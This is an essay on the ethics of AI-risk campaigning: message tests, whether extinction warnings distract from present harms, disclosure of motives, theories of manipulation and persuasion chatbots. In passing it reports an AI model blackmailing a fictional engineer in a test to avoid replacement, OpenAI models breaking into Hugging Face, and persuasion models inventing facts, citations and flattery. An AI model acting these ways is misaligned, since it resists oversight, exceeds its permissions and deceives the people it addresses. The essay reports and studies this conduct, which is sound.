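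Some evidence points the other way. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the share of the audience at the Harvard event who said reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to rise. Neither result shows how a stranger would react to one sentence about extinction on a phone, which is closer to what Seismic tested.

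### What a real incident changed

Seismic's test took place nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and almost a year before Coxon resigned. By October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Nobody has repeated the test, so extinction may no longer rank last.

Focus groups from that summer suggest what might have changed. In late July and August, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, played scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The results are in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

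The July script's case for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the company replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to both groups.

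This fits the explanation Trippenbach's group gave for *The Day After*, but the comparison is loose. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Its summary gives no scores or number of participants. It also leaves out the human decisions behind the break-in, the main point of Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*.

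In the first round of focus groups, people supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The measures were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, an emergency off switch, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the measures.

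### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have long feared that such warnings will make people forget the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics were right, a campaign that cared about jobs and children would have a reason to keep quiet about extinction.

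*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

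The table shows how the answers of people who saw the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. "Capability" is how likely people thought it was that AI would or could cause the harm, and "impact" is how serious they thought the harm would be if it happened.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
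| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem a little more plausible, by about a quarter of a point. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in February they raised it slightly. The one sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which was borderline significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests and didn't recur in June. Every group in the June experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

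So a campaign can mention extinction without much fear that its audience will stop caring about jobs. But the experiments measured people's answers right after they read a few headlines, and the critics were also worried about institutions, which have to choose between priorities. A minister with one AI bill to pass, for example, has to choose what goes in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

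The result also supports Seismic's strategy less than it may seem to. That strategy depends on concern spreading in the other direction, from jobs and children to catastrophe, but Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on the effects of extinction headlines.

### The case for starting with jobs and children

The present harms are worth campaigning about even if no AI system ever escapes control. Euronews (2026) reported that seven in ten people in a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after families brought lawsuits linked to teenagers' deaths. A campaigner who talks about these harms answers questions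 people already have, as the mental-models method recommends.

Choosing which issue to talk about is also an ordinary part of politics. People often support the same law for different reasons, and a parent who asks for independent checks on chatbots and gets them loses nothing if the campaigner was also worried about pandemics.

The strategy's supporters add that some of the same laws would address both concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues say a scandal about chatbots and children could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help with catastrophic risk. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into "the environment". They also cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of a teenager's death and now covers far more than the content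 that harmed her.

### The case against

The overlap is the weakest part of this argument, and Trippenbach's group calls it the "least proven claim" in its essay. The group warns that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving anyone the means to check a dangerous system. Past campaigns are not encouraging. Activists got cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but in Waging Nonviolence (2025) Social Change Lab described such victories as local and disconnected, and said that they had not addressed the larger risks.

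The table gives a rough judgement of how far some possible laws would serve each purpose.

| Law | Jobs | Children | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for retraining | Yes | No | No |
| Age limits on companion chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Safety tests before release | Hardly | Yes | Only if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| Compulsory incident reports | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if they cover systems still inside the laboratory |
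| A ban on superintelligence | Perhaps, in the long run | Hardly | Yes, if it can be enforced |

"Safety testing" can mean checking whether a chatbot flirts with teenagers or whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The two checks need different experts, and a law that requires the first may not require the second. In 2025 California passed separate laws, one on companion chatbots and one requiring the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Campaigners who want a law on catastrophic risks may have to ask for it directly.

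A campaign that never mentions its main worry also hides the speaker's reasons, so people can't ask whether the proposed law suits their problem or the campaigner's. In September 2026 the campaign strategist Chris Rose proposed halting the construction of data centres. *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* (Rose, 2026) says openly that the purpose is to slow the development of AI models. It also says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." Many residents who oppose a data centre are worried about water and electricity bills. If the company offered to pay the bills and recycle the water, they might welcome the building, and a campaigner who wanted AI slowed would then be working against them. Residents who knew this from the start could decide whether they wanted that ally.

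Engagious planned to win credibility by talking about present worries and then to "harness that credibility" when it brought up catastrophe. Its script does at least mention both. But being right about electricity bills doesn't make anyone more likely to be right about loss of control, and listeners who trust a speaker on the second because of the first may not be weighing the argument.

Such a campaign also risks being found out. No experiment has measured how the public reacts on learning that a campaign about children was mainly about extinction, but opponents of regulation already accuse "doomers" of having hidden motives, and Seismic and Engagious have put their strategies online. Seismic Foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes the foundation as "dedicated to making responsible AI a human priority". Someone who read only that phrase and later came across the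 footnote about mortal danger could reasonably feel misled.

### What disclosure would change

A campaign can lead with jobs or children and still say what else worries it. For example:

> We want outsiders to test AI systems before companies release them. Parents have told courts that chatbots harmed their children, and testing could catch some of these dangers earlier. Our group exists mainly because we think AI could escape human control and kill very many people. Many experts think that is unlikely. You can support this law without agreeing with us about that risk.

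A campaign's disclosure has to describe the group's motives accurately. If the members care about chatbots and children only as a way to get attention, the disclosure would have to include that, and they would do better to choose another subject.

Two of the findings above suggest that a campaign may lose little support by admitting that its main worry is extinction. Engagious found that people supported specific rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so admitting the fear need not drive them away. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that mentioning extinction makes people care less about nearer harms. Seismic's ranking points the other way, but Seismic compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs and did not test a message that contained both.

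Suppose a leaflet that mentions only children wins 1,000 signatures, and the same leaflet wins 850 if it also says that the group's main worry is extinction. Suppose also that half of the 1,000 signers would withdraw if a newspaper revealed that worry. If the chance of such a story is *p*, the group can expect to keep 1,000 × (1 − *p*/2) signatures from the first leaflet, which falls to 850 when *p* is 30%. Above 30%, disclosure wins more support as well as being more honest. For a group whose strategy is already online, the chance of exposure seems higher than that.

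A trial could replace these guesses. Researchers would randomly give people the leaflet with or without the disclosure, count how many in each group signed a real petition, then tell everyone the campaign's main worry and let them withdraw their signatures. People who withdrew after reading the leaflet without the disclosure would be indicating that the omission had mattered to them.

If a campaign disclosed that its main worry is extinction, a parent could ask why a law about chatbots also covers models that no child will ever use, and the campaigner would have an answer ready. An age limit would still not protect people from an engineered pandemic.

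## When does advocacy become manipulation?

A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and later learns that its organisers mainly feared human extinction may feel used, even if every sentence in the petition was true. Whether the organisers manipulated the parent depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. Most place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no real choice. Robert Noggle, who has his own theory, surveys the rival accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026).

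### Rival accounts of manipulation

Some manipulation would bypass reason, as subliminal advertising would if a hidden message could make people buy a drink without giving them anything to think about. But manipulators often need their targets to reason. Suppose a campaigner with no religious faith quotes scripture to a congregation to win its support for a ban on superintelligence. This works only if the churchgoers reason from their beliefs to the ban. The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason therefore leaves out cases like this one. Widening the definition to cover every influence that isn't a reason would include too much. A photograph of a diseased lung may give smokers no new information, and a smart suit gives an interviewer little information about the candidate, yet neither is obviously manipulative.

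Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains the parent's complaint well, because the organisers hid their main reason. But some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and people usually notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty.

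Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when someone dwells on a minor point and neglects what matters for the decision. Iago does all of this to Othello. But a friend who threatens to sulk unless you sign a petition may give you no false belief, since they really will sulk.

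This account also has to specify whose standards count. Noggle (1996) uses the manipulator's own, so a campaigner who is sincerely certain of doom can terrify an audience without manipulating anyone. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls Noggle's account the most significant of the recent attempts at a definition. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty. On their view, nobody can tell whether the campaigner is manipulating people without knowing how large the risk is, which is itself in dispute.

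Michael Klenk avoids both problems by looking at how much care the speaker takes. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. A video maker who tries out titles until one attracts viewers, as Drew Spartz did with "murder", could be manipulative in this sense while believing every word of the film.

Manipulation can also be pressure that stops short of force. In an example from a 1986 book on medical consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in without being convinced. Telling someone "A good parent would sign this" works in much the same way. But manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Iago can deceive Othello without pressing him to do anything. Most philosophers who discuss pressure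 therefore treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

Noggle (2025) tries to explain both trickery and pressure with one theory, in which manipulators cause people to make mistakes. The mistake may be a faulty belief or feeling, or giving in against one's better judgement. But someone who signs something to stop a friend sulking may have sensibly decided that signing is better than putting up with the sulking, in which case the friend has used pressure without causing a mistake.

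Shlomo Cohen concludes that no definition of manipulation will fit every case, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of the typical features it has. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, it is more useful to name the feature that bothers people and ask whether it is a problem.

### When fear fits the facts

On Noggle's 1996 account, a campaigner may frighten people if fear suits the situation. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, applies a similar standard. Smoking kills about half of long-term smokers, and people who stop at 30 gain about ten years of life, so an advertisement that frightens smokers into quitting gives them an accurate sense of their risk. A leaflet that frightens parents with the claim that vaccines cause autism misleads them, because studies have found no such link. Simpson wrote the article partly to criticise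 chiropractors who scare people about a disorder for which there is no evidence.

An appeal to fear can also fail this standard when the claim is true but the fear is out of proportion. For example, showing people film of a real shark attack just before they go swimming would probably frighten them far more than the danger warrants.

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ so widely that nobody can say how much fear would be proportionate, but a speaker can still show what the fear is based on. Someone who says "I think the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, most forecasters think it is far lower, and here is why I disagree" may well frighten people, but listeners know which estimate they would have to accept to share the fear. If listeners would be less afraid after learning that other experts disagree, their fear depends partly on not knowing about the disagreement.

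### How a true statement can manipulate

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her position, but she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Anna believes her conclusion and gives Bob only true statements and sound reasons. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob because Anna has decided for him which evidence he may consider.

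A campaigner could manipulate listeners without saying anything false. Suppose he tells them about the test in which Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed a fictional engineer, which he thinks reveals a real danger. He leaves out that the researchers had limited the model to blackmail or accepting replacement, because he expects listeners to make too much of that limit, even though they would want to know about it.

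Breakey allows speakers to put their best points first, and to leave out objections if they have only two minutes. Lack of time doesn't justify the omission in a long discussion or a series of newsletters, and hiding an awkward fact in small print doesn't count as mentioning it. Breakey also doesn't consider a one-sided case rational manipulation if the audience has compelling reason to expect one, as it does from a salesperson or a politician.

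The audience's expectations are often unclear, however. Breakey gives the example of a doctor who wants a patient to accept a treatment but also has to obtain informed consent. An AI researcher in a newspaper interview may be in a similar position. She may think of herself as campaigning, while readers expect a scientist's balanced judgement. She can prevent the misunderstanding by telling them that she is campaigning.

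The hardest objection is that the stakes might justify manipulation. Breakey accepts that rational manipulation might be justified in rare and urgent cases where a great deal depends on it, and human extinction would seem to qualify. Noggle's entry describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which seems justified. But the interrogator knows that there is a bomb, whereas the campaigner is relying on a disputed estimate. The terrorist also has no right to keep the location secret, while voters are entitled to make up their own minds about AI. And opponents who sincerely believe that slowing AI will delay cures for millions of people could claim an equal right to mislead.

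### The dispute over candour

Climate scientists argued about this question long before AI researchers did. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists have to include all their doubts, but that as human beings they also want to reduce the danger. He said this requires public support and media coverage, which are easier to get with frightening scenarios and simple statements that barely mention doubt. Each scientist, he said, had to decide what "the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

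Critics have quoted the remark ever since, often without its last sentence, as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate. The full remark describes a temptation without recommending that scientists give in to it, but "balance" was a poor word because it suggests that a scientist may trade some honesty for effect. Schneider later recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with detailed articles and books. This advice is practical for a placard, as long as people can find the longer text.

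In *The Ethics of Scientific Communication Under Uncertainty* (2014), Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer name five principles for how scientists should communicate: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. They argue that some of these principles matter in themselves, while others are means that scientists can trade against each other.

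Their main example is a cautious statement that could mislead. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet estimate. The IPCC said so, but a coastal planner who noticed only the numbers could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. An AI company that reports only the dangers its tests can measure could mislead people in the same way.

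In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, honest, sincere or transparent. One of his examples is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, when someone published private emails between climate researchers. As Breakey explains the argument, many people have an idealised picture of science, so they mistake ordinary practices, such as leaving out some data sets, for misconduct and doubt sound conclusions. If experts owe the public true beliefs, they may do better to keep such details private. John does say that scientists must avoid "wishful speaking", and he rules out deceiving people for any purpose other than improving what they know.

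More information can leave people with a less accurate belief. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* presents a philosopher's case that some forms of openness reduce trust. In vaccine experiments by Petersen and colleagues, however, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust in health authorities.

Experts have also been badly wrong about what people can bear to know. Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that the patients would kill themselves. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them.

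Breakey objects that John treats people's beliefs as instruments to adjust, and that concealment leaves the idealised picture of science in place, where it could cause the same misunderstanding again. People may also discover the concealment. According to Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), trust begins to erode when people suspect that someone is withholding information from them for their own good. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

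Even if John is right about climate science, his argument is of little help to people who warn about AI. It applies where experts have reached a well-supported conclusion that openness might obscure. Researchers have reached no such conclusion about AI catastrophe, and their disagreement is one of the main things the public needs to know.

### Saying what you fear about AI

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately wanted AI development to stop but thought a halt impossible. These people argued for milder measures in public and hid their real view so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, even when each statement is true, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

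Nate Soares makes a related argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), urging people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so plainly, including those who work in politics. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who mentions extinction with embarrassment teaches the audience to find it embarrassing.

Campaigners who tailor their message, such as Trippenbach and colleagues, who focus on jobs and children, reply that they are choosing a subject people care about. Talking about one true concern before another isn't lying, and Breakey too accepts that a speaker may emphasize some evidence. Nobody could mention every belief that bears on a policy.

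Leahy and Alfour's definition is too broad if any false impression counts, because every short statement leaves some, but it is right about impressions that matter to the listener's decision. For example, an adviser who believes AI could cause human extinction might ask a legislator to support safety tests for chatbots. She needn't start by talking about extinction. But if the legislator says, "At least you're not one of the doomsday people", and she smiles and doesn't correct him, she has let him rely on something false. He may use it to decide how far to trust her, or to predict what her organisation will ask for next.

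When researchers conceal their fears, they also mislead people about how widely those fears are shared. If a hundred researchers are frightened and each tells the press only about bias and job losses, both the researchers and the public will think that few others in the field share the fear. Hendrycks described something like this among industry leaders before the 2023 extinction statement.

Soares's claim that candour also persuades is harder to judge. He relies mostly on his own experience, and the message tests that ranked extinction last compared written sentences, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a speaker's manner. If he is wrong, candid campaigners will win less support, but the argument that concealment is dishonest doesn't depend on this claim.

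### Tests for a campaign, and how they fail

Campaigners can follow Barnhill's advice by asking specific questions about their own methods. Each question below has exceptions, so a bad answer is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove manipulation.

One test for manipulation is whether the method would work equally well for a false claim. If a film convinces 40 viewers in 100 whether or not its message is true, the 40 conversions are no evidence for the message. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding this test is. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The table gives the results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with belief measured from 0 to 100.

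| Version of the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet when the model was free to invent evidence, it promoted them about as well as it refuted them. So ordinary argument fails the test if the speaker may make up facts. A better test is whether the method would work equally well for a false claim *if every statement had to be accurate*. Under that rule, the model lost about two-thirds of its ability to promote the theories but kept most of its ability to refute them. It still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points,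 perhaps partly because, as Breakey warns, a speaker can select true facts to support a false conclusion.

People can't be relied on to notice when advocacy becomes manipulation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Nobody can supply such feedback about human extinction, and in the study, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded participants who didn't get feedback 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

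This test also classes some innocent methods as manipulative. A photograph of a diseased lung, for example, would frighten people just as much if smoking were harmless. The test does show that the photograph adds no evidence, so the rest of the message has to provide it.

A campaign passes what Breakey calls the "sunlight test" if it could explain its method to the audience without losing the effect. Anna fails because her method stops working once Bob knows what she is leaving out. One weakness of the test is that open pressure passes, since a guilt trip can still work after a full explanation. Another is that successful manipulation can win its victims' approval. Someone whom a misleading film has convinced that everyone is about to die may be grateful for the film. Campaigners should therefore describe the method to people who have not yet seen the message and ask whether they would want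 to be addressed that way.

Admitting to deception and correcting it afterwards can leave people less convinced than they were at the start. When Costello and colleagues told participants that an AI with its safeguards removed had misled them, and the AI corrected its false claims, belief in the conspiracy theories fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The corrections may explain all of that drop, so it doesn't show how people react to learning they were deceived.

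One test of whether advocacy is manipulative is whether it leaves people better able to disagree. A reader who has learned how an AI might come to hide its aims, and which step critics doubt, can argue with the writer, while someone who remembers only a frightening image can't. But a person who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre doesn't help anyone argue and isn't manipulating them, and campaigners who think time is short may see themselves in that position. However, a theatre audience can soon check whether there is a fire, whereas campaigners who warn about AI are asking for costly laws on the strength of an argument. People's own impressions are also a poor guide to whether they are being manipulated. Participants in the same experiments rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a conspiracy theory than when it was refuting one.

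One check is whether the message includes the strongest objection. The campaigner who left out the limits of the blackmail test would have failed it. But a speaker can pass by choosing a weak objection and refuting it. A 1999 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages which raise an objection and refute it are, on average, more persuasive than one-sided messages, so including an objection can itself be a persuasion technique. A campaign could ask somebody who holds the objection to write it, or at least to approve the wording. This matters more for a leaflet, which usually goes unanswered, than in a courtroom or formal debate, where an opponent will speak next.

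### Choosing vivid cases on purpose

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using this heuristic to make AI a more pressing political issue. They note that the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they recommend telling vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be".

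This does badly on the tests. A story about one child diagnosed with autism after a vaccination spreads fear just as effectively, even though vaccines don't cause autism. A campaign would also struggle to say afterwards, "We told you about this death because we expected you to overestimate how often such deaths happen." Readers don't learn the true frequency, so they have little to use against anyone who exaggerates it.

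The proposal is easier to defend than its wording suggests. Every campaign has to use some example, and a single case can show that a harm is possible and terrible, which may be enough to justify a precaution. But choosing an example because it will distort people's judgement is different from choosing it because it explains the danger. Noggle's entry illustrates the difference with a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival off the train just as the doors close.

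Campaigners might also defend vivid stories as a correction to the availability heuristic, which already works against warnings of extinction because nobody can remember one. But they couldn't tell when they had corrected for it enough, and a story about a chatbot and a teenager is no evidence about extinction. They can address the bias openly by saying that the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about a new technology. They can still tell the stories if they add a sentence such as "We don't know how often this happens, and it may be rare."

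### A chatbot built to convince

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, October 2025) announced a chatbot that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. "X-risk" means existential risk, and "pilling" is internet slang for converting someone to a view. Visitors give their age and profession and say why they aren't worried, and the chatbot answers their objections. Samin considered about a third of its replies "basically perfect". After a reply, the site asks visitors to rate it on a scale that goes up to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46, apparently out of 10, though at least one person who gave zero was already convinced.

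A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Samin posted the announcement, reported that the chatbot had cited a survey figure of 69% and a passage that did not appear in the paper, and that every link it gave was dead. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the site warned visitors about invented links and that few conversations centered on surveys. He also pointed out that the chatbot had told the critic that no representative survey shows most machine learning experts expecting doom. Samin seems not to have intended to deceive anyone. On Klenk's account, the question is whether he took enough care that the chatbot gave people real reasons, and an invented survey figure is not a real reason.

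Another reader asked whether the same approach could persuade people of anything, including that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the chatbot depends on being right, because most conversations are about the actual arguments. But he shares its instructions only with allied organisations, because someone could change them to argue for anything. One commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defended him by distinguishing a tool that people could misuse from one that works just as well for falsehoods. The distinction is fair, and Costello's results suggest that instructions to be accurate can make a chatbot work less well for falsehoods. Samin could test whether they did so here by building a second chatbot that argues the sceptics' case under the same instructions. If the two chatbots changed equally many minds,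 a visitor's new opinion would mostly depend on which site they had opened.

Tuning such a chatbot to persuade more people risks making it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. But for one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

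The researchers estimate that in the most persuasive set-ups a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive set-ups therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more wrong. An honest persuader may therefore lose little persuasiveness by removing the false ones, but someone who looks only at how many minds changed has no reason to check for them. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Costello and colleagues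 found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. Collecting users' age and profession may therefore do little to make Samin's chatbot more convincing, though he also wants this information to learn which arguments suit which audience. The possibility of flattery is more worrying, because Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most associated with success, and Samin says his chatbot sometimes tells people what they want to hear in long conversations.

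The chatbot is more open. One visitor said the site seemed intended to convince people, which made him wary, and suggested that it start by asking about their views in a friendlier way. Samin refused to present it as simply interested in people's opinions, because that would be misleading. He was right to refuse, and an honest persuader should probably expect such wariness.

It is less clear that the chatbot leaves people better able to disagree. One user told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and that this was reason enough to stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. He already accepted a risk of about 83% and the policy that Samin's warning supports, so there was little left to gain except complete agreement. Visitors also have to supply the objections themselves, and the chatbot always replies last. The site could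 offer a page written by a sceptic, and it could ask visitors to state the best argument against its view instead of asking whether they had changed their minds.
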